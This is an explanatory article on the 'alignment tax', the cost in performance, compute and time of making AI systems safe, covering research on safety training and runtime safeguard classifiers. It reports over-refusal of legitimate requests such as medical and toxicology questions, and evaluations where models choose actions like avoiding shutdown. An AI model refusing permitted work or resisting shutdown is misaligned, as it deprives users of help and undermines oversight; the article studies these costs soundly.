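# The Alignment Tax: What AI Safety Measures Cost and Whether Customers Will Pay

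## What the alignment tax is and how it is counted

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra cost of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system safe, compared with building and selling it without the safety work. It can be money, staff time, computing power, delay, or a less capable product. The term comes from alignment, the branch of AI research that tries to make systems do what people want, and now also covers the filters and refusals that companies add to commercial products.

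The definition depends on a comparison between two systems, and usually only one of them exists. Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers medical questions but declines some of them as dangerous. To measure the tax, someone would need a second chatbot built with the same data and computing power, and by equally good engineers, but without the safety work. A rival's chatbot is a poor substitute because it will differ in many other ways.

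The word "tax" is misleading in several ways. No government collects an alignment tax, and a firm can avoid it by skipping the alignment work. *What is an alignment tax*, an introductory explainer, cautions that the term covers more than money. The word also implies that the amount must be above zero, which some researchers dispute.

### Where the idea came from

The argument predates the term "alignment tax". In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power, both trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have a better than 25% chance of success, while the other takes every shortcut. Yudkowsky expected the careful project to take longer by at least 50% or two years, whichever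 is less. Its programmers would have to write extra monitoring code, test more, wait longer for colleagues to approve changes, and reject fast solutions that nobody could inspect.

That 50% is based on analogies to space probes, which no one can repair after launch, and NASA software, which by the essay's figure cost 100 times as much per line as ordinary code. No AI project had supplied a measurement, and the essay concerns a system far more powerful than anything on sale in 2017. The form of the comparison, which holds everything equal except the care taken, has lasted.

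According to Wiktionary, the first recorded use of the term "alignment tax" was in a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Yudkowsky had counted it in calendar time, but Christiano meant the gap in ability between an AI that is robustly trying to do what its user wants and one that is simply as competent as possible.

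Christiano also defined the tax more narrowly than most people do now. In a comment on *AI alignment landscape*, the 2019 post in which Christiano shared the talk, the researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that the tax applied only to alignment. Christiano treated making a system competent as a separate problem, one that included most work on reliability. Later writers dropped this restriction, and some use the term for effects other than cost. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) uses it for a loss of variety in a trained model's answers. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) uses it for side effects among values, where training a model to give one value more weight also shifts the others. Either effect might matter to a customer, but neither is a cost in the accounting sense until someone shows what the customer loses by it.

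### Paying the tax or shrinking it

Christiano saw two responses, which Shah set out in a 2020 issue of the Alignment Newsletter. One is to help get the tax paid. That can mean convincing important actors, such as companies and governments, to care about alignment, or making agreements that help them accept the cost together. Shah's example of such an agreement is the OpenAI Charter, the company's published statement of principles.

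The other response is to reduce the tax through technical research. Researchers could make an easily aligned kind of AI more competent, so that developers give up less by choosing it, or they could find ways to align the kinds developers already use. Christiano worked on the second approach and hoped to find a general method for converting a whole class of algorithms into an alignable form, so that every later improvement to the originals would carry over to the safe versions. Without such a method, the safe version falls behind each time the ordinary one improves, and researchers have to repeat the alignment work.

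The two responses support each other. A company that would accept a 5% loss of performance may refuse a 50% loss, so research that shrinks the tax also makes more companies willing to accept it. In a 2022 passage that Wiktionary quotes, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reasoned similarly. They wanted a training method without the tax because a tax gives people a reason to use more capable but unaligned models.

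### From no tax to a prohibitive one

If the alignment tax is zero, a developer loses nothing by aligning a system and so has no reason to release an unaligned one. At the other extreme, according to *What is an alignment tax*, an aligned system would take forever to develop, need infinite computing power, or be completely useless, so the only choice would be between an unaligned system and none. The explainer describes the real tax as likely to fall somewhere in between. The tax on a single model can also differ between tasks. In a small experiment, *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that one training method left a model's performance on one task practically unchanged and severely damaged it on another.

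The alignment tax can also be negative, meaning that safety work makes a system more valuable than it would have been without it. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, argues for seeking out designs whose safety properties are part of what makes them capable. This is attractive because if a safety technique also improves the product, competition spreads it, and nobody has to persuade companies or negotiate an agreement.

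However, a developer out for profit would adopt the safety methods that improve its product and could stop there. A technique that makes a chatbot more helpful doesn't make it profitable to add another whose only effect is to prevent a rare disaster.

### Leike's three kinds

Measurements of the alignment tax rely on several technical terms. A pretrained model has been trained only to predict text, using an enormous body of writing. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. Training from human feedback is a form of fine-tuning in which people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second rates highly. Inference compute is the computing power a model uses each time it answers a request, as distinct from the power used to train it. A benchmark is a fixed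 set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI who later joined Anthropic, divided the tax into three types in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from the early days of ChatGPT.

The performance tax is the ability or usefulness that the finished system loses through alignment. If the unaligned model scores Z on some capability and the aligned model scores lower, the difference is the performance tax on that capability. For example, an assistant might refuse to tell a parent how much fever medicine is too much because the question resembles one about poisoning. The running cost is the part of this tax that recurs with every use, in extra computing, slower answers or wrongly refused requests.

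The development tax is what a company spends on alignment before release. It covers researchers' time, computing power, and payments for human feedback, such as wages for people who read pairs of answers and mark the better one.

The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having one aligned well enough to sell. If alignment work delays a homework helper from August to November, the product misses the start of the school year. Leike credits this category to the researcher Richard Ngo. It needs its own heading because spending more money can eliminate only part of the delay. Training from human feedback runs in sequence, from collecting prompts to a final round of human evaluation, and even a larger staff cannot start training on comparisons before people have made them.

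Kokotajlo (2020) had earlier made a similar division in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, which asked whether a safe system could match its rivals on performance, cost and date. His cost category covers both building and operating a system, whereas Leike's development tax stops at release. Kokotajlo was mainly interested in which kind of shortfall is fatal, which depends on the contest. If the first project to reach some level of ability wins everything, a system that is twice as capable and half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days late. In an economy that changes over decades, a 100-day delay hardly matters, but a small price disadvantage might.

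A developer can also reduce one kind of tax by increasing another, so a low figure for one doesn't mean the total is low. When OpenAI trained the first version of InstructGPT, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, scores fell on some benchmarks. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining data back into the fine-tuning, which reduced the performance tax but required extra development work.

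### What counts as "without the safety work"

The alignment tax can be positive or negative depending on the baseline. Leike compares the aligned model with the pretrained one, which makes a poor assistant because it only continues text. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, so the tax on usefulness is negative against that baseline. A stricter comparison would use a model with the same helpfulness training but no training to refuse. Leike acknowledges that content restrictions may carry a further performance tax, which the preference figures don't include.

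*Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the more general point that alignment is hard to separate from capability. Programmers want a chess system to win, so a system that wins more often is both more capable and better aligned with their intentions. Training from human feedback began as an alignment method, and the post tentatively concludes that it also brought large gains in ability. The two have not become easier to separate since then. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report, gains in ability increasingly come from post-training, the refinement of a model after its main training. Fine-tuning for safety also happens at that stage, so a developer's accounts may not list it separately.

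### Turning lost performance into money

A three-point drop on a benchmark means little to a finance department, so Leike measures how much more inference compute the aligned model needs to match the score from before alignment. If it needs T% more, the tax on that capability is T%.

One way to spend the extra compute is to generate several answers and keep the best, which researchers call best-of-n. Suppose the aligned model matches the old score only when it generates two answers per request and keeps the better one. It then uses twice the compute, so the tax is 100%.

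Now suppose it needs four answers, but only on 10% of tasks. Out of every 100 tasks, 90 take one answer each and 10 take four, which makes 130 answers where the unaligned model would have written 100. The tax is 30%. Leike's essay says 40%, from multiplying 4 by 10%, but that counts the first answer as an extra when the company would have paid for it anyway. The same multiplication would put two answers on every task at 200%, double Leike's own figure. In general, if a fraction f of tasks needs n answers, the extra cost is

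f × (n − 1).

In this example, a business that would have spent $1,000 a month on inference spends $1,300. This calculation leaves out the cost of picking the best answer and assumes there is a way to identify the difficult tenth of tasks.

Extra answers also help only if they differ from one another. *The Alignment Tax* reports that ten answers from an aligned model all amounted to the same answer on 40% of its test questions, or 79% under a second way of grouping the answers. On questions like these, best-of-n adds compute costs without recovering any lost performance. A model can also refuse a legitimate question repeatedly, so that four attempts use four times the compute and still produce no answer. Leike's conversion therefore suits losses of accuracy, where another attempt has a fair chance of doing better, but it can badly understate the tax from a blocked request.

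The effect of an alignment tax also depends on what the percentage applies to. Leike considers AI systems that do alignment research. If that research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before any tax, a 1,000% tax would raise the cost to 11% of the budget. A company might well accept that, while a 30% tax on every answer it sells could hurt it far more.

The cost per request of a one-time alignment tax falls as usage grows. If a developer spends $10 million on safety before release, that comes to one cent per request over a billion requests and a tenth of a cent over ten billion. A 30% tax on inference, by contrast, stays at 30% however many requests arrive.

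### Four separate questions

Four questions about the tax are separate: how large it is, who bears it, who would choose to pay it, and who could make a business of reducing it. A developer, meaning a company that trains a general model and sells access to it, may absorb the cost as lower profit or raise its prices to deployers, the businesses that build the model into their own products. The parent who gets no answer about fever medicine also bears part of the tax, without being charged for it. Some customers who pay the tax would not choose to. A hospital might gladly pay more for a safer model, while a games studio paying the same surcharge would drop it if it could. A firm that can cut a developer's tax from 30% to 10% has a business only if enough developers would otherwise have paid the 30% rather than skipped the safety work.

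## Performance lost when a model is trained to be safe

A language model stores all its skills in one set of numbers, called weights. Safety training changes these weights, and the ones that help produce a refusal may also help the model translate French or add numbers.

Training goes in small steps. For each harmful request and the refusal the developer wants, a program works out the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the error would grow if that weight rose a little. The program then moves each weight slightly the other way. Other skills have gradients too. If g_safe is the gradient of the error on safety examples and g_skill is the gradient of the error on, say, arithmetic, then a step of size η changes the arithmetic error by about

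−η × (g_safe · g_skill).

The product in brackets is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, negative when they conflict, and zero when they are at right angles. A safety step therefore improves arithmetic when the product is positive and damages it when the product is negative. If a model trains for thousands of steps on safety examples alone, the damage builds up because nothing corrects it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, treat this interference as one important cause of lost ability among several. Others include poorly chosen training data and badly calibrated refusals.

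Training can also make a model needlessly cautious. If every dangerous-sounding question in the training examples is refused, the model may learn to refuse anything that sounds similar. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found a mild form of this in InstructGPT. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that the outcome couldn't be predicted accurately. They suspect this happened partly because they had told the people rating answers to reward humility.

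### Score before minus score after

Sun and colleagues measure the performance tax in the usual way, as the benchmark score before safety training minus the score after it. The tax is negative, a bonus, if the score rises, but some definitions exclude this case. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which deals with reasoning models, sets the tax at zero whenever the score stays the same or rises.

Subtracting a model's score after safety training from its score before gives different results on different tests. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,000 safety examples. Its score on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, stayed at 34.18. Its score fell 7 points on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, and 8 points on AdvGLUE, which uses deliberately misleading wording. A company could truthfully report either no loss or an 8-point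 loss from the same training, depending on which test it chose.

Small differences in benchmark scores can also be misleading. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites an analysis of 60 popular benchmarks, which found that the top models scored close together on 29 of them. On such a benchmark, a one-point drop after safety training may be noise.

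### InstructGPT and the first repair

Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model at the time, with two versions they had trained on human feedback. They trained one on feedback alone. While training the other, they mixed in text from the original pretraining, which penalized updates that made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The table shows results for the largest model, which has 175 billion weights. "Few-shot" prompts included some solved examples, and "zero-shot" prompts included none. The last column divides the points regained by the points lost.

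| Test | GPT-3 | Feedback training | With pretraining text | Share of loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading), few-shot | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 | all |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 | 76% |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic), few-shot | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 | 74% |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 | 15% |

The repair looks good in one DROP row and poor in the other, though both rows use the same questions and models. Most of the zero-shot loss came before the feedback stage, when training on answers written by people lowered the score to 15.79.

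Mixing in old text roughly doubled the training time of that stage. Ouyang and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of penalizing a smaller model for differing from the original model. Even at 100 times its usual strength, the penalty didn't restore the scores, and the model became worse at what the raters wanted.

These figures mainly measure the performance lost in turning a text predictor into an assistant, because the baseline is a pretrained model, though they are often quoted as the loss from making a model safe. The paid raters preferred the assistant's answers to GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues had told those raters to put helpfulness to the user first, and the resulting model would often comply with harmful requests.

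### Larger models

The alignment tax may shrink as models grow. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested a very mild intervention, a prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. Small models wrote worse code when the prompt preceded the task, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights wrote better code. The prompt slightly lowered scores for models of all sizes on Lambada, a word-prediction test, but changing the format of the questions affected scores much more.

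A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the small models can't have lost their ability to code. Askell and colleagues presume that the prompt confused them, and they warn that stronger interventions might still reduce performance. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported a similar pattern for training that does change the weights. Small models had "severe" alignment taxes, while the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models improved on zero-shot tests and did about as well as before on few-shot ones.

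OpenAI's results don't fit this pattern. On few-shot SQuADv2, feedback training without the repair lowered the 1.3-billion-weight model's score by 10.8 points, the 6-billion model's by 10.0 and the 175-billion model's by 17.8. The largest model started with the highest score, but it also lost the largest share of it, about a quarter. Size may reduce the tax for some methods and tests, but these experiments don't show that a developer can rely on larger models to remove it.

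### Averaging the old model with the new

If training has changed a model's weights too much, a developer can partly reverse the change. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) did this by averaging each weight's values from before and after feedback training. Its main test model, OpenLLaMA-3B, had learned from examples of helpful and harmless answers. As feedback training went on and the model's answers earned higher ratings, it got steadily worse at reading and translation. Its common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined.

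Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the alternatives tested, such as stopping early and penalising large changes. On two of three benchmarks it also beat replaying pretraining text, even when the replayed text was four times the size of the feedback data. This was still only about 0.01% of the original pretraining text, which may be why replaying it preserved so little performance.

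The share of the loss that averaging removes depends on how far back toward the old weights the developer chooses to go. Moving closer to them restores more skill but usually loses more alignment. But when Lin and colleagues averaged only the layers nearest the input, which handle basic features of words, both the ratings and the other skills improved. They then developed a version that varies the mix by layer, which did better than uniform averaging, though they acknowledge that some tax remains.

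### Reasoning models

Safety training can greatly reduce the accuracy of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with s1.1-32B, an open model that had been trained to reason but had no safety training afterwards. It measured the model's accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and on GPQA, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully. Reasoning training had raised average accuracy from 40.8% to 63.4%, but also the rate of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%.

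Huang and colleagues then trained the model separately on two safety datasets, making five passes through 1,000 examples from each. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a flat refusal, while SafeChain uses long chains of thought.

| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
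| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points, and the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the harmful questions. For each point they cut from the rate of harmful answers, DirectRefusal lowered accuracy by about half a point and SafeChain by about a quarter of a point.

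One plausible explanation is that a thousand examples of very brief thinking taught the model to think briefly about everything, but Huang and colleagues didn't test this. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better trade-off, which complicates that explanation.

Results for other models varied. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost only 1 point on GPQA after SafeChain training, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain data and the style was familiar. But the distilled model's rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO, lost 8 points on GPQA, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

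The SafeChain paper found that its data could improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues say their own results contradict this. Some of the disagreement could be chance. One of the mathematics tests has only 30 problems, so SafeChain's 10-point loss there amounts to three more wrong answers. DirectRefusal lowered the score on a set of 500 problems from 91.6% to 48.8%, which is too large a fall to attribute to chance. Still, the experiment used short, crude training that didn't try to protect other skills, and a commercial developer would presumably do better. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) concluded that remedies reduce the loss but leave a slight drawback.

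### Removing the conflicting part of each update

Sun and colleagues propose a remedy that modifies the gradients. They take a small set of general examples, about 200 each for helpfulness and truthfulness, and calculate which directions of weight change would affect performance on them. They then subtract the part of each safety update that lies along those directions and apply the rest. They recalculate the directions every few steps because they shift as the model changes.

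They compared this method, gradient projection, with mixing in general data and with averaging weights. Each model went through two rounds of safety training, first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. In the table, IFEval measures how well a model follows precise instructions, and StrongReject measures how well it resists harmful requests. Higher scores are better on both.

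| Method | Qwen IFEval | Loss removed | Qwen StrongReject | Llama IFEval | Loss removed | Llama StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 64.33 | | 44.83 | 67.28 | | 56.59 |
| Safety training alone | 51.94 | | 95.53 | 43.25 | | 99.87 |
| With general data | 56.93 | 40% | 73.16 | 59.15 | 66% | 75.73 |
| With weight averaging | 60.44 | 69% | 73.44 | 62.11 | 78% | 83.29 |
| With gradient projection | 63.96 | 97% | 97.14 | 57.67 | 60% | 94.48 |

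On Qwen, projection removed nearly all of the loss and kept the safety gain. On Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, averaging restored more of the lost skill than projection did but lost much more of the safety gain. Recovering performance by partly undoing the safety training doesn't really reduce the tax, so the performance and safety scores have to be read together.

Projection protects only the skills its reference examples cover. Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 73.50 to 72.14 with safety training alone and to 70.64 with projection, about twice the loss. In another test, using only truthfulness examples as the reference restored most of the model's factual accuracy but made it worse at following instructions. A developer therefore has to know in advance which skills customers would miss. Projection also lengthened a training run from 1 hour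 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, though mixing in general data took over 4 hours.

The baseline models in these experiments had already had some safety training when Alibaba and Meta tuned them for release. The figures therefore measure only the performance lost to further safety training.

### Starting during pretraining

All of these methods are meant to change the behavior of a model that has already been trained. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried to influence behavior during the initial training. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For one version, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents they had added, in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations.

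Each test question described a situation in which an AI could choose between a good action and a tempting bad one, such as avoiding shutdown. The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. The documents had covered scenarios like those in the questions, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on a second set of questions with no matching documents. Filtering out most discussion of AI without adding documents lowered the rate on the first set only from 45% to 31%.

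The average score over seven ability benchmarks fell by at most 4 percentage points. The method adds to later safety training rather than repairing the damage that such training does, so there is no "share of loss removed" to calculate. Its advantage remained after all the models had gone through the same further training. When given a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the method.

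A developer can use the method without starting over, since adding the documents only in the last tenth of base training gave most of the benefit. However, picking the better of two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task, and the experiment doesn't show how a far larger model would respond.

### Newer models

Outsiders can't measure this loss for the strongest commercial models, because companies seldom release the version from before safety training. Open models give some indication. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared base models with their finished versions on a test of language ability in 101 languages. Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion weights, lost 4.7 points on average, while the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 lost 9.5. The loss shrank between generations of Alibaba's models, from 2.2 points for Qwen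 3 to 1.0 for Qwen 3.5.

So newer models don't reliably lose less performance. But the comparison covers everything after pretraining, and safety training is only part of that. Raw points can also be misleading. Guessing would score 50% on this test, so a model that drops from 54% to 52% in a rare language has lost half its real ability, while one that drops from 90% to 88% has lost only a twentieth. In raw points, the languages with the least training text didn't look worst affected, mainly because the models had so little ability in them to lose.

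*Thomson* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a different kind of training, which shifts a model towards a chosen set of values. Models of two sizes gained roughly 75 points on the paper's measure of those values, while their general capability stayed within a point of its starting level. Refusals of unsafe requests fell by only 0.8 points. This suggests that a model's behaviour can change a lot without the model losing much capability, but it doesn't show how much capability a model loses when it is first taught to refuse.

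### A geometric theory

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) offers a theory for predicting the tax before training, which would save developers a lot of trial and error. While a model processes a request, each layer holds a list of d numbers, called a representation, which can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space. Young assumes that moving this point in one direction makes the model safer, and that moving it in another makes the model better at some capability, such as mathematics.

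Safety training shifts the point. Developers usually penalise training that moves a model far from where it started, so the shift can't be longer than some limit B, the change budget. The safety gain, ΔS, is how far the shift goes in the safety direction, and the capability change, ΔC, is how far it goes in the capability direction. If α is the angle between the two directions, the greatest safety gain available for a given capability change is

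ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

Young defines the alignment tax rate, τ, as the overlap between the safety direction and the capabilities. For one capability, τ = cos² α, where α is the angle between the safety direction and that capability's direction. A developer who allows no change in capability can still gain B√(1 − τ) in safety, where B is the gain possible without that restriction.

Suppose B = 1 and α = 60°. With ΔC = 0, the safety gain is sin 60°, or about 0.87. The maximum gain is 1, which requires the whole shift to be in the safety direction. Because that direction is partly aligned with the capability, the capability also rises, by cos 60° = 0.5.

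With α = 120°, the developer can again gain 0.87 in safety without losing capability. But raising safety from 0.87 to 1 now lowers capability by 0.5, so a company under competitive pressure would be tempted to stop at 0.87.

| Angle α | Tax rate τ | Safety gain with no capability change | Capability change at maximum safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87 | +0.5 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
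| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The tax rate τ is 0.25 at both 60° and 120° because squaring the cosine removes its sign. τ therefore measures the amount of overlap but doesn't show whether safety training lowers or raises capability. At 0° the equation gives ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together, while at 180° capability falls by as much as safety rises. Young nonetheless describes an angle near 0° as the hard case, in which improving safety reduces capability almost one for one.

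The same geometry shows a drawback of gradient projection, which removes the overlap whether it hurts or helps. Removing the overlap avoids a loss in capability when the angle is 120°, but at 60° it loses a gain in capability and some safety.

Young also divides the tax rate into two parts:

τ = τ₀ + R(d).

The second part, R(d), arises because a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features overlap by accident. They overlap less in a wider model, which has a larger d. If the directions are random, m unrelated capabilities add about m/d to the tax rate on average. With 100 capabilities, that is 0.1 in a model with 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 in one with 10,000. The benefit of width disappears if m grows as fast as d.

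The first part, τ₀, doesn't shrink as models grow, because it comes from the tasks themselves. In Young's example, persuasive and manipulative writing both require a sense of what readers believe and what moves them, so a bigger model can't fully separate the two. If this is right, people who disagree about whether scale will solve the problem could each be correct about different skills.

The theory rests on the strong assumptions that safety and capability behave like straight-line directions and that the shift is small, since a large one could change the directions themselves. The equations describe average behaviour, not what happens when someone deliberately tries to break the safeguards. They also take the safety direction as given, so a developer could follow the wrong one with very little loss of capability. The result that part of the loss shrinks also depends on unrelated features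 overlapping roughly at random.

Young presents the theory's fit with earlier experiments as illustration, not evidence, because many other theories would fit them too. Some of those experiments also fit only loosely. Young cites Huang and colleagues as showing that reasoning suffers more than other abilities, but their main experiments tested only reasoning. Young also argues that low-rank training, which restricts updates to a few directions, should barely disturb other skills. But when Sun and colleagues used a low-rank method for both rounds of safety training on Llama, the model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 67.28 to 16.82.

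Young suggests testing the prediction about size by plotting the tax on each task across a family of models. Sun and colleagues found that after one round of safety training, IFEval scores fell by 5.4 points in a Qwen model with half a billion weights, 3.3 points in one with 3 billion and 7.0 points in one with 7 billion. The loss didn't shrink steadily as model size increased, but three models and one benchmark are too few to confirm or rule out the prediction. A stronger test would be to measure the angles first, predict which skills will suffer, and only then train the model.

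## The cost of running safeguards after release

A developer pays for safety training once per model, but the safeguards it runs around the finished model add a cost to every request. This running cost is easier to see than usual with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released in November 2026, because they are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes Mythos's more permissive safeguards as the only difference between them.

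Outsiders usually have no unguarded version of a model to compare with the guarded one. Mythos comes close, but it still has the model's safety training and some safeguards of its own, so the gap between the two products reflects only the cost of the stricter safeguards.

A toxicologist at a drug company might ask Fable how a compound in snake venom lowers blood pressure. The question is reasonable, since research on toxic components of snake venom led to captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes. But a poisoner might ask something similar, and the safeguards have little more than the text to distinguish the two.

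### Screening the question and the answer

In a typical system, the question first passes through a safeguard classifier, a separate model that scores how likely the text is to be harmful. If the score is above a set threshold, the system blocks the request. The developer pays for the extra computing, and the toxicologist may wait slightly longer for the first word of the answer. A second classifier scores the answer as the main model writes it, so the toxicologist doesn't have to wait for the whole answer to be finished and checked. This classifier can cut the answer off partway.

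*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) measured what such a system costs. The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language. The one for chemical weapons, for example, permits explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model uses the rules to generate thousands of training examples for the classifiers. The researchers built both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

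The classifiers increased the computing needed to answer requests by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. The model with classifiers blocked 95% of attempts to trick it into giving dangerous answers, compared with 14% for the model alone.

An earlier prototype had refused about 44% of traffic, which made it unsellable. Sharma and colleagues fixed this largely by describing harmless topics in more detail and adjusting the thresholds. The subject matter also affected the error rate, and the improved method wrongly flagged about 1.74% of traffic when it covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones.

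In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced the computation needed for screening by running the compute-heavy classifier on only a small part of the traffic. A linear probe checks everything first. The probe is a weighted sum of numbers that the main model has already computed while answering, so it adds very little computation. For one mid-sized open model, they estimate that the probe would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

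The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, where a separate classifier scores the exchange and the system combines the two scores. The probe can have a high false-alarm rate because it only passes exchanges on and doesn't refuse them. The table compares four designs, with the computation used by the older pair of classifiers set at 100.

| Design | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
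|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that scores both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% figure is a share of the old screening cost, not of the cost of running the model. Anthropic estimates that the later system needs about 1% extra computing, which is consistent with 3.5% of the first system's 23.7%, or about 0.8%. For every $1,000 a developer spends on answering requests, screening would have cost $237 with the first system and costs about $10 with the later one.

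Cunningham and colleagues' final design refused 0.05% of requests, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by their own version of the older design. They compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% in the original paper, which makes the improvement look larger. Two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one. All these rates include correct refusals, so the share of legitimate requests refused is lower.

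OpenAI also screens in two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first stage looks for a topic such as biology. Such a filter would send nearly all of a toxicologist's questions to the second stage. This uses more computing power but need not block any of them. Cunningham and colleagues give no overhead figure for OpenAI's system or for any of Google's, so Anthropic's 1% may not be typical of the industry.

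The 1% figure also may not apply to Fable. It comes from a system that guarded an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against requests about weapons of mass destruction, and Fable's classifiers cover far more.

### When a classifier blocks legitimate work

When Anthropic launched the first version, Fable 5, in June 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. Anthropic reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so that figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of queries. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that over-refusal depends heavily on how much a developer covers, however good the classifier is.

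In most Claude applications, a flagged request to Fable goes to an older or less capable model instead of simply being refused. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, cybersecurity requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Claude Opus 5. The toxicologist therefore gets an answer from a different model than the one the company chose. Businesses that connect their own software to Fable have to set up this fallback themselves.

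The loss in performance on general work can be small. Anthropic reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks. The gap was wider for the previous versions on a related test, Terminal-Bench. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 because the cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

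*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* also reports results for Agents' Last Exam, another test of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps). Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. These rates imply that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. If those tasks were about as hard as the rest, the safeguards lowered the overall score by 0.8 points.

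The same article reports a much bigger loss on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, where Fable 5's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Blocked questions were probably counted as wrong, because Opus 4.8 would have answered many of them correctly if they had been passed to it. A business that hasn't set up this fallback would also get no answer to blocked questions.

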